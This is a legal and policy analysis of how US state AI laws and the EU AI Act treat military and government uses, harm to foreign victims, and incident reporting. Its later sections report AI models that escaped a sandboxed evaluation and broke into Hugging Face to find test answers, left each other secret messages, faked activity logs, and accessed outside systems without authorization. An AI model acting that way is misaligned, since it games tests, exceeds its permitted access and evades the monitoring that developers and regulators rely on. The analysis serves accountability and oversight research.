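Harms caused by a government's own use of AI often do not count. The California, New York and Illinois laws exclude risks from lawful activity by the US federal government. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model in a cyberattack that killed sixty people in Nairobi, those deaths would not count, but they would if another country's military carried out the same attack. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever government uses them. Developers of general-purpose models probably still have their own duties under the Act despite that exclusion.

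### What the federal exclusion removes

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and New York and Illinois copied the phrase. The exclusion isn't limited by location, so it would cover a lawful federal operation that killed sixty people in Ohio. But the United States conducts most of its military operations abroad, so most of the people affected are foreigners.

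The exclusion matters less than it appears to, because the list of causes already leaves out most military uses. If a model recommends targets and an officer approves an airstrike, the model is under meaningful human oversight, so the deaths normally fall outside the definition whichever country the officer serves. If a model attacks without that oversight, the attack counts only if it is a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, such as murder. A soldier who lawfully kills an enemy in war does not commit murder. The exclusion therefore matters mainly for unsupervised cyberattacks, models that evade control, and expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

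None of the three laws specifies which country's law determines whether an activity is "lawful". An American cyber operation in Kenya could be legal under US law and a crime under Kenyan law. An American court would probably apply US law, which still sets some limits. For example, deliberately attacking a hospital in wartime can be a federal war crime, in which case the exclusion would not cover it.

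When its incident report is due, the developer may be unable to tell whether a government operation was lawful, because the relevant facts may be classified. The company would probably have to take the government's word.

A lawful operation that goes wrong is a harder case. Suppose a US agency uses a model to disable a militia's server, and the model then attacks hospitals without authorization. The government could argue that the risk came from its lawful operation. The better reading is that the model's unauthorized actions are not an activity of the government.

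This argument may not matter for incident reports, because the exclusion qualifies only the term "catastrophic risk" and developers have to report a deadly loss of control whether or not the exclusion applies. The literal text of all three laws would require the developer to report the attack on the hospitals.

### Contracts, public developers and state agencies

Under a second exception, California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A Pentagon contract that forbade the developer to disclose an incident could therefore override California's reporting duty. The New York and Illinois texts have no such clause, though federal secrecy law would still override them for classified information.

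The laws may not apply at all to a government that trains its own model. The New York State Senate's text and the law passed by the Illinois General Assembly both define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, and only a person can be a frontier developer. California's law does not define "person".

The Louisiana Legislature's engrossed bill excludes lawful activity of "the state or federal government". "The state" presumably means Louisiana, so harm from a lawful operation by Louisiana's police would not count, but harm from one by the Texas police could. The distinction between states makes little difference to people abroad.

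### Where the exclusion came from

The exclusion was a late addition. The July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the definition without it, but it was in the bill by September 5. The committee's next analysis lists it among the concessions to opponents, without identifying which opponents wanted it or why.

California more likely wanted to avoid a conflict with the federal government than to stay within constitutional limits. The exception for federal contracts fits that motive, but no published explanation confirms it. A state may not regulate the federal government's own operations, but SB 53 regulates the companies that supply the models, and states have more freedom there. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let a state require suppliers to report the liquor they shipped to military bases and to label the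 bottles. California could probably have required some reports about models sold to the military too.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over a similar phrase. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the company to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

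The two sides were arguing about uses that the state definitions would largely exclude. If the Pentagon lawfully used a fully autonomous weapon and it killed sixty people abroad, the federal exclusion would apply. Only the company's terms and the law that binds the military would restrict such a use.

The restriction on surveillance in those terms also had a territorial limit. It protected Americans, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The restriction on autonomous weapons had no such limit and would mostly have protected people outside the United States.

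A company's terms are also easy to lose. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The safety framework that California requires deals with catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so a promise about lawful federal uses might not be an enforceable part of it.

### The EU excludes purposes, not governments

By contrast, Article 2(3) of the AI Act, in AGORA's copy, excludes AI systems to the extent that companies sell them, or anyone uses them, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The user can be any government or a private contractor, and the use does not have to be lawful. The exclusion also covers a system that nobody has put on the EU market, if its output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

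The table applies the exclusions to an unsupervised cyberattack that kills sixty hospital patients in Nairobi.

| Who uses the model | California, New York and Illinois | Louisiana bill | Does the EU exclude the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military, lawfully | Does not count | Does not count | Yes |
| US military, unlawfully | Counts | Probably counts | Yes |
| Another country's military | Counts | Probably counts | Yes |
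| Louisiana state agency, lawfully | Counts | Does not count | Only if the purpose is military, defence or national security |
| Criminal gang | Counts | Probably counts | No |

The words "in so far" mean that the Act can cover some uses of a product but not others. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a company that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but an army may use that system without complying. The Act also applies when an army lends a military system to a relief operation, even temporarily.

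The exclusion grew during the negotiations to cover national security. The Commission's original proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" (ECNL, *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, 2022). National security is a much vaguer category. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) explains that the EU's Court of Justice distinguishes it from ordinary public security mainly by how serious and specific the threat is. A developer can hardly know how serious or specific a threat will be when it puts a system on the market.

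She also argues that the final wording conflicts with a 2020 judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*. In that case, the court held that the national security exception covers purely governmental activity, and that EU law still applies when a state imposes duties on private companies. The AI Act's exemption also covers private contractors. If the court applied the same reasoning to the Act, companies working for intelligence agencies could lose the exemption.

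### Does the exclusion reach general-purpose models?

Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems. Two later paragraphs of the same article, on scientific research and on testing before release, refer to "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters evidently excluded models where they meant to. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also mentions models when describing the research exemption, but only systems when describing the military one.

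The counterargument rests on the paragraph's first sentence, under which the whole Regulation, including its rules on models, does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. If France's intelligence service commissioned a model for its own use, the AI Act would probably not apply to that model.

When a developer sells the same model to banks, hospitals and armies, the EU can regulate it as a commercial product without taking over any state's defence policy. The developer should therefore have to test the model and reduce systemic risks whoever its military customers are. Unlike the American definitions, the EU's definition of systemic risk has no exception for government activity, but because it refers to the Union market, it will usually exclude deaths in Nairobi.

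The exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act could matter most for incident reporting, because a "serious incident" has to involve an AI system. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI agents, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system. If an army used such an agent to attack hospitals, the developer could argue that Article 2(3) excludes the agent, so there is no serious incident to report. The model inside the agent would still be subject to the Act, but the developer might never report the deaths to the AI Office.

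Civilian and military products often overlap in this way. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes how militaries repurpose commercial models, and suggests that governments may need to insulate military AI from them. It suggests this for security reasons, including the presence of personal data in commercial models' training material. But separate military models would also fall more clearly under the EU exclusion, and so escape duties that apply to a shared model.

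### South Korea and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act, like the EU's law, excludes AI used only for defence or national security. A commercial model that the army also uses should therefore remain under the Korean Act's safety duties. It is not obvious from the Act's wording whether the exclusion extends to another country's military.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excludes national defence entirely. A state may also choose not to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights. This condition resembles the word "lawful" in the American state laws, but it expressly refers to international law, which foreign governments share.

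Vogiatzoglou finds even this exception hard to justify, since the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. She points out that the convention still binds states when they use AI. International law governs how far such obligations protect people in other countries.

### Why lawmakers exclude these uses, and who bears the cost

The EU's first reason is that its treaties leave national security to the member states, so a law that regulated their intelligence agencies would invite a legal challenge. The second is that other law already governs the use of force. Recital 24 calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) also argues that rules on lethal autonomous weapons should be international rather than regional.

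The second reason is good for battlefield weapons but weaker for spying and covert cyberattacks, because the laws of war apply mainly in armed conflict. They also bind armies more directly than the companies that build their models. For national security, the recital relies instead on member states' responsibility, national rules and the "operational needs" of the agencies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that similar exclusions recur across its sample, and that governments often regulate these uses through unpublished documents. When they do, outsiders cannot tell whether a secret rule protects people abroad or no rule exists.

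People abroad also have few ways to object. A Kenyan cannot vote out an American president who approves a cyber operation in Nairobi. The victims' families cannot easily sue either, because the main US statute that allows negligence claims against the federal government excludes claims arising in a foreign country. After American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, its owner sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that judges could not review the decision to attack.

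Non-citizens can face a similar problem inside Europe. Statewatch's *Cop out* criticizes the AI Act's security exemptions for police and immigration agencies, and says the development of security AI is largely hidden from public debate. Data protection law fills part of the gap. Companies established in the EU have to protect personal data whatever a person's nationality or residence, though an American contractor handling Kenyan data could well be outside EU law. Vogiatzoglou's statement that data protection law does not reach systems that process only the data of people outside the EU is therefore too broad.

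Removing the exclusions from the frontier laws would do little to stop a military operation, since the American laws mostly require disclosure. The exclusions matter more after an attack, when they can let a fault in the model go unreported. Sixty deaths caused by a military agent can reveal the same fault as sixty caused by a commercial one, and the faulty model may also be running in civilian hospitals. Lawmakers could keep the details of an operation secret and still require the developer to report the fault to an official with a security clearance.

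## What happens in practice when the harm falls abroad?

Usually nobody has a clear duty to tell the government of the country where the harm happened. Under the American state laws, developers report incidents to American offices, and under the EU AI Act they report to the AI Office in Brussels. New York and the EU may pass information to a foreign government but don't have to. The leading companies' own definitions of catastrophe don't mention any country, though some cover only harms with thousands of victims. In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and California decided that its reporting duty did not apply, for reasons unrelated to where the harm happened.

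### How the companies define catastrophe

California requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks. According to AGORA's copy of the Act, they must also review their frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The frameworks therefore change often, and the figures below apply to the versions named.

The definitions of harm in four AI companies' safety frameworks do not depend on where the victims live. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has the clearest numbers, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, gave almost the same figures as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 refers to severe harm but uses a list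 of dangerous capabilities instead of a number of deaths. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 describes outcomes to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with moderate skills.

Sixty deaths would fall far below the threshold in OpenAI's definition, whether they happened in San Francisco or Nairobi. But a company can't avoid California's threshold of 50 people by setting a higher one of its own, because the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that threshold is part of how it defines catastrophic risk. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law.

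Location can still matter indirectly, because some capability tests assume well-defended targets. In OpenAI's 2025 version, a model can reach the "High" level for hacking by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Meta's test is whether a model could break into a fully updated company network that follows best practice. A model could meet neither test and still be able to kill patients in a hospital with outdated software, though it might reach OpenAI's level through an alternative test, based on finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for badly defended victims.

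The companies can also weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### Who would tell Kenya?

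Suppose the attack in the hospital test case happens in January 2027, when all three state laws will be in force. If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident, which can be a police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction".

The Kenyan police have jurisdiction over deaths in Nairobi and could help move the patients, so telling them should satisfy the duty. Arguably, the developer even has to tell them, since no American agency could protect the patients as quickly. But the laws require notice to only one authority, and a company could read the words "as required by law" as referring to duties it already has. A California State Assembly analysis describes the notice as a report to law enforcement, without specifying which country's. In practice, an American company would probably call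 the FBI.

The ordinary incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. None of the three laws requires the developer to name the country, though the developer would presumably do so in the statement.

Neither California's nor Illinois's list of bodies that may then receive the report includes a foreign government, and a court would probably treat both lists as complete. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the New York State Senate's text lists ongoing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies among the things to consider. The office could probably inform Kenya's health ministry, which is a governmental entity in ordinary English. The next provision exempts forwarded reports from New York's public-records law, which suggests that the drafters were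 thinking of agencies in New York, but that exemption would cause no problem if the recipient were abroad.

New York's office may also forward summaries of the risk assessments that companies make when they use models internally. The California and Illinois clauses on forwarding don't mention these summaries. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) objects that such information is much less useful if it stays in a state agency. A summary could also be more useful to Kenya than an incident report, because it might arrive before anyone died.

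Louisiana's bill has the most outward-looking reporting form, which also includes a question about whether the incident threatened infrastructure outside the state. For the Nairobi attack, the answer would be yes. But the bill lets the state send the report only to its own legislature and governor, the federal government, and state or federal agencies. The drafters may have been thinking of infrastructure in other US states, such as ports in Texas. Louisiana's officials would learn that the attack had endangered a foreign hospital, but the bill gives them no express power to warn the country concerned.

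Once the federal government has a report, the state laws don't stop it from telling Kenya. They don't require it to either.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers report serious incidents to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities", meaning the authorities of member states (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. They want the United States to use this route, and Kenya could too if it had such an agreement. Without one, the Commission could still issue a general warning that left out confidential details.

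| Law or bill | Deadline for the developer | Who may receive the report afterwards | Duty to tell Kenya | Power to tell Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Arguable, only in the 24-hour case | None stated |
| New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | "Other governmental entities" | Arguable, only in the 24-hour case | Probably |
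| Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Arguable, only in the 24-hour case | None stated |
| Louisiana (bill) | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Legislature, governor, federal government, state and federal agencies | Arguable, only in the 24-hour case | None stated |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Authorities of member states; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | None | Yes, with an agreement |

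People in Kenya could also report the attack themselves if they knew or suspected which model was responsible. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal that accepts incident reports from members of the public, and the Act doesn't require them to live in California. The office has to review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

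### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, apparently without any human telling them to. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test, KQED reports.

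As far as anyone knew in July, the harm fell mainly on Hugging Face, which Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* calls an American platform. But Hugging Face has users in many countries, and it was still unclear whether the models had taken customers' or partners' data. Nobody suffered a physical injury.

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force. Without any injuries, the only kind of critical safety incident that could apply was a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena divide this into three conditions:

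- **Deception:** the models may have deceived OpenAI, but in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **No test designed to produce the behavior:** this condition was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and did not expect an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk:** this was the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused limited financial damage and was a long way from mass casualties.

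They conclude that the incident was arguably not reportable. KQED gives a simpler reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which applies only to incidents of deception, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to produce the deceptive behavior.

State officials agreed that no report was due. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

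Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that strengthened the case for reporting. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks much like deceiving a developer to evade monitoring, which was the condition in doubt in July. Whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is still debatable, but hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together is better evidence of that than one agent cheating on a test.

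California's SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and it wouldn't have covered it if the company had been in Nairobi. In September, Mission Local cited a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover that incident either. If either attack had injured anyone, whether in New York or in Germany, the developer would probably have had to report it as a loss of control. So far, more real incidents have been excluded because the harm wasn't severe enough than because of where it occurred.

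Several authorities learned of the Hugging Face attack anyway. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). California's attorney general opened an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records from the company, with little success.

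It is unclear how early OpenAI could have warned anyone. OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, but it limited the outside investigators to the 18 days of activity from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

### Did the EU have to be told?

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under EU law, though future incidents may not be. They note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. This seems to conflict with European Parliament member Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Both could be true if OpenAI contacted the Office only when it published the post, or later.

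The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, wherever the property is. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, so it is uncertain how much damage to a company's servers would count as serious harm.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also describes a dispute about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2 exempts testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI had already launched one of the models in this case, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the exemption helps the company less. If the unreleased model alone had escaped, OpenAI would have had a better argument that the Act didn't apply, even if the victim had been a hospital in Lyon.

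In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarizing a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests also concerned an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On November 24, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) still listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among current developments.

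A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. A foreign government that relied on the EU to pass on warnings would face the same uncertainty and would also depend on what companies chose to disclose.

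### The US-China channel

Direct communication between governments could avoid some of these problems. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel would give a foreign government a way to get information that the state laws don't provide.

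Its main benefit would be preventing a misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's model attacks hospitals in Chengdu without human direction. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to servers in the United States and conclude that the US government was behind it. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. He replied that "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and that it would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. A quick message explaining that a commercial model had escaped might prevent retaliation, if China believed it.

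As a Cold War precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. That agreement at least described what each side had to report. How useful the AI channel is will depend on whether the two governments can agree on a similar description, and whether it includes attacks that kill people but don't threaten war.

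The channel also requires the US government to know what happened. In July, OpenAI identified its own models only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. SB 53 then gives a developer 15 days to report to California, which may decide not to inform the federal government. A government can also refuse to answer. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon.

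The Nairobi attack would fall outside the channel's purpose because it involves neither China nor its citizens. Kenya would need its own arrangement or a voluntary warning from the US government.

### Changes to reporting, and the missing figures

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On November 18, the state announced its next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

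Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and reports of incidents that reveal unexpected or dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would partly do this. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add language on containing models.

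Changes like these would help people abroad without mentioning them. If a company has to report that its model escaped, the duty begins before anyone is hurt, so no one has to decide whether foreign victims count. The information would still go to American officials first.

By early December 2026, California had published no figures on the critical safety incidents reported since the law took effect in January. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first annual report and lists no reports as filed.

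A low number in that report could mean that there were few serious incidents or that companies were not reporting them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The published information must be anonymized and aggregated, and the Act doesn't require the office to show in which countries the harm occurred.

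## When does a territorial limit change the result?

A territorial limit changes the result when a disaster kills enough people to pass a law's threshold but too few of them die in the jurisdiction that made the law. The limit would not exclude human extinction, but it does exclude an attack on a single foreign city, however many people die there. Whether it excludes a pandemic depends on how many of the deaths occur in the jurisdiction. Even when a law covers a danger, lawmakers may spend too little on protection if they count only harm to their own residents.

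### The formula

Let D be the number of people a disaster kills worldwide, s the share of them who die in the jurisdiction, and T the casualty threshold. Without a territorial limit, the law applies when D is greater than T. With a limit, it applies only when

s × D > T

Dividing both sides by s gives D > T/s. The limit therefore matters only when D is above T but no higher than T/s. In the earlier example, where an attack killed 30 people in Kenya and 25 in California, s is 25/55, or about 45 percent. With T at 50, a California-only law would apply to an attack with that split only if the attack killed more than 110 people in total.

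The state laws count serious injuries together with deaths, so D should strictly include both. Using deaths alone keeps the arithmetic simple.

If a disaster kills people evenly across the world, s is the jurisdiction's share of world population. The American figures below are for July 2025 and come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). The world total of 8.215 billion is World Bank data from FRED's *Population, Total for World*. The EU figure of 452 million is an official estimate for January 2026, given in *Where in the EU is the population growing the most?* (Thomas, 2026).

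| Jurisdiction | Share of world population | Worldwide deaths at which local deaths reach 50 | Population as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5.5% | About 910 | 9 million |
| United States | 4.2% | About 1,200 | 6.8 million |
| California | 0.48% | About 10,400 | 790,000 |
| New York | 0.24% | About 20,500 | 400,000 |
| Illinois | 0.15% | About 32,300 | 254,000 |

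These results are hypothetical because the three state laws have no territorial limit and the EU Act has no casualty threshold. The same limit would have very different effects in different places. If each state counted only deaths within its borders, an evenly spread disaster that killed 15,000 people would count as a catastrophe under California's law but not under New York's or Illinois's.

### Extinction, a pandemic and one foreign city

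Human extinction would kill everyone in the jurisdiction, so s × D equals its population. The population of the United States is 6.8 million times the threshold, and California's is about 790,000 times the threshold. A territorial limit would therefore not help a developer, though the developer could still argue that extinction was not a foreseeable risk of its model.

A pandemic is harder to classify, because some countries suffer far more than their share. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States and more than 7 million worldwide, according to figures in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). The American share of deaths, s, was therefore roughly 18 percent, more than four times the American share of world population. At that rate, American deaths would reach 50 when the worldwide total was about 280, instead of the 1,200 it would be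 if deaths were proportional to population.

The true American share was probably lower, because many countries undercounted their Covid deaths. If the real worldwide total was 14 million and the American count was complete, s was about 9 percent, and the number of deaths required worldwide rises to about 540. A country could also be hit less hard than average. If the American share of deaths were only 1 percent, about 5,000 people would have to die worldwide.

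A territorial limit can also delay when a law reaches its threshold. Suppose a model helps someone release an engineered virus that kills 60 people by the end of the first week, and the total then doubles every week. A law without a territorial limit reaches its threshold in week one. If the deaths are spread evenly across the world's population, a law that counts only deaths in the United States reaches it in week six, when the total is 1,920, and a law that counts only deaths in California reaches it in week nine, when the total is 15,360. A real outbreak would start in one place, so a law limited to deaths elsewhere could take even longer to reach its threshold.

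A regulator might not have to wait that long, because catastrophic risk includes foreseeable harm, and a contagious virus in Jakarta is a foreseeable danger to Los Angeles. But a developer that wanted to delay its report could point out that few people in California had died so far.

If an attack killed people only in one foreign city, a law limited to deaths on US territory would count none of them. It would treat sixty deaths in Nairobi the same as four million.

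A limit based on citizenship gives a slightly different answer, because large cities have foreign residents and visitors. In 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassy in Nairobi and killed 213 people, 12 of them Americans. Under a law that counted only US citizens, the share of deaths counted, s, would have been 5.6 percent. At that proportion, an attack would have to kill about 890 people for more than 50 of them to be American.

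Cyberattacks can also spread far beyond their targets. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017, got into multinational companies' networks and caused more than $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. The formula also applies to monetary damage, with T at $1 billion. For an attack that size, a US-only law would apply if slightly more than a tenth of the qualifying damage was in the United States.

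### Before an attack, nobody knows where it will happen

The value of s is fixed only once a disaster has happened. Before then, a developer has to consider many possible disasters, each with its own s and D, and averaging these values gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a model can attack hospitals without human direction. The next attack would kill 60 people and is equally likely to hit any of 100 cities, four of which are American. The expected number of deaths in the United States is 2.4, far below the threshold, but there is a 4 percent chance that all 60 deaths would occur there. Whether a 4 percent chance is "material" is open to argument, but a developer can't dismiss the danger by citing the average.

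A territorial limit therefore removes fewer dangers from a risk assessment than it removes disasters from an incident report.

### Whether a law applies, and how much a life counts

The threshold determines whether the law covers a danger. Someone must then decide how much precaution the danger justifies, which depends on the weight they give to each life. A government can set a threshold that extinction would easily meet and still give no weight to most of the people who would die.

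Take a safeguard that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, as Jones notes. Multiplying each population by one in a million gives the average number of lives saved:

- California saves about 39 of its own residents, worth $394 million, and rejects the safeguard.
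- The United States saves about 342, worth $3.4 billion, and buys it.
- The world saves about 8,200, worth $82 billion at the same value per life, and would buy it even at eighty times the price.

Extinction would count as a catastrophe under all three laws. California's law would cover that risk with or without a territorial limit, but a Californian official who counted only harms to Californians would reject a precaution whose benefits to humanity far outweighed its burdens.

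The three state laws mostly leave this decision to the developer. The weight given to harms would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, because its licensed verifiers would compare a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk. A verifier who recognized extinction as a catastrophic risk but counted only American deaths would underestimate the loss by a factor of 24.

### Is counting your own citizens enough?

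A territorial limit may not change the result for dangers that threaten everyone. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if it counts only Americans alive today. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that agencies apply to road safety.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these imply at least a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85 percent in a decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one in the next ten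 years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They next consider a package of measures that includes vaccine research, protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand.
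2. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The government pays at the start and the benefit comes ten years later. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

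These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. If each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent, that reduction is worth about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

Jones, an economist, reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He ran 10 million simulations, varying the size of the AI risk, how much of it spending could remove and the value of a life. In 65 percent of them, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of national output every year to reduce the risk, without counting future generations.

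Shulman and Thornley illustrate the argument's limit with a more expensive measure, which also lowers the risk by 0.1 points but costs $1 trillion. On the cautious assumptions, it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not pay for it alone, but a coalition of countries should.

The other countries would not have to value lives very highly for this to work. The measure saves 5 million lives worldwide on average, about 4.8 million of them outside the United States. To cover the missing $354 billion, the coalition would have to pay about $73,000 for each life saved outside the United States, while the United States would pay about $3.6 million for each American life, after discounting.

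### Small and poor countries

A smaller jurisdiction has a weaker case for acting alone, because it pays the same price for a measure that protects the whole world but counts fewer of the people saved. In the calculation, California has about 12 percent of the American population, so the $400 billion package would be worth only $77 billion to Californians under the cautious assumptions. Under the more optimistic assumptions, it would be worth $960 billion to California but only about $310 billion to Illinois.

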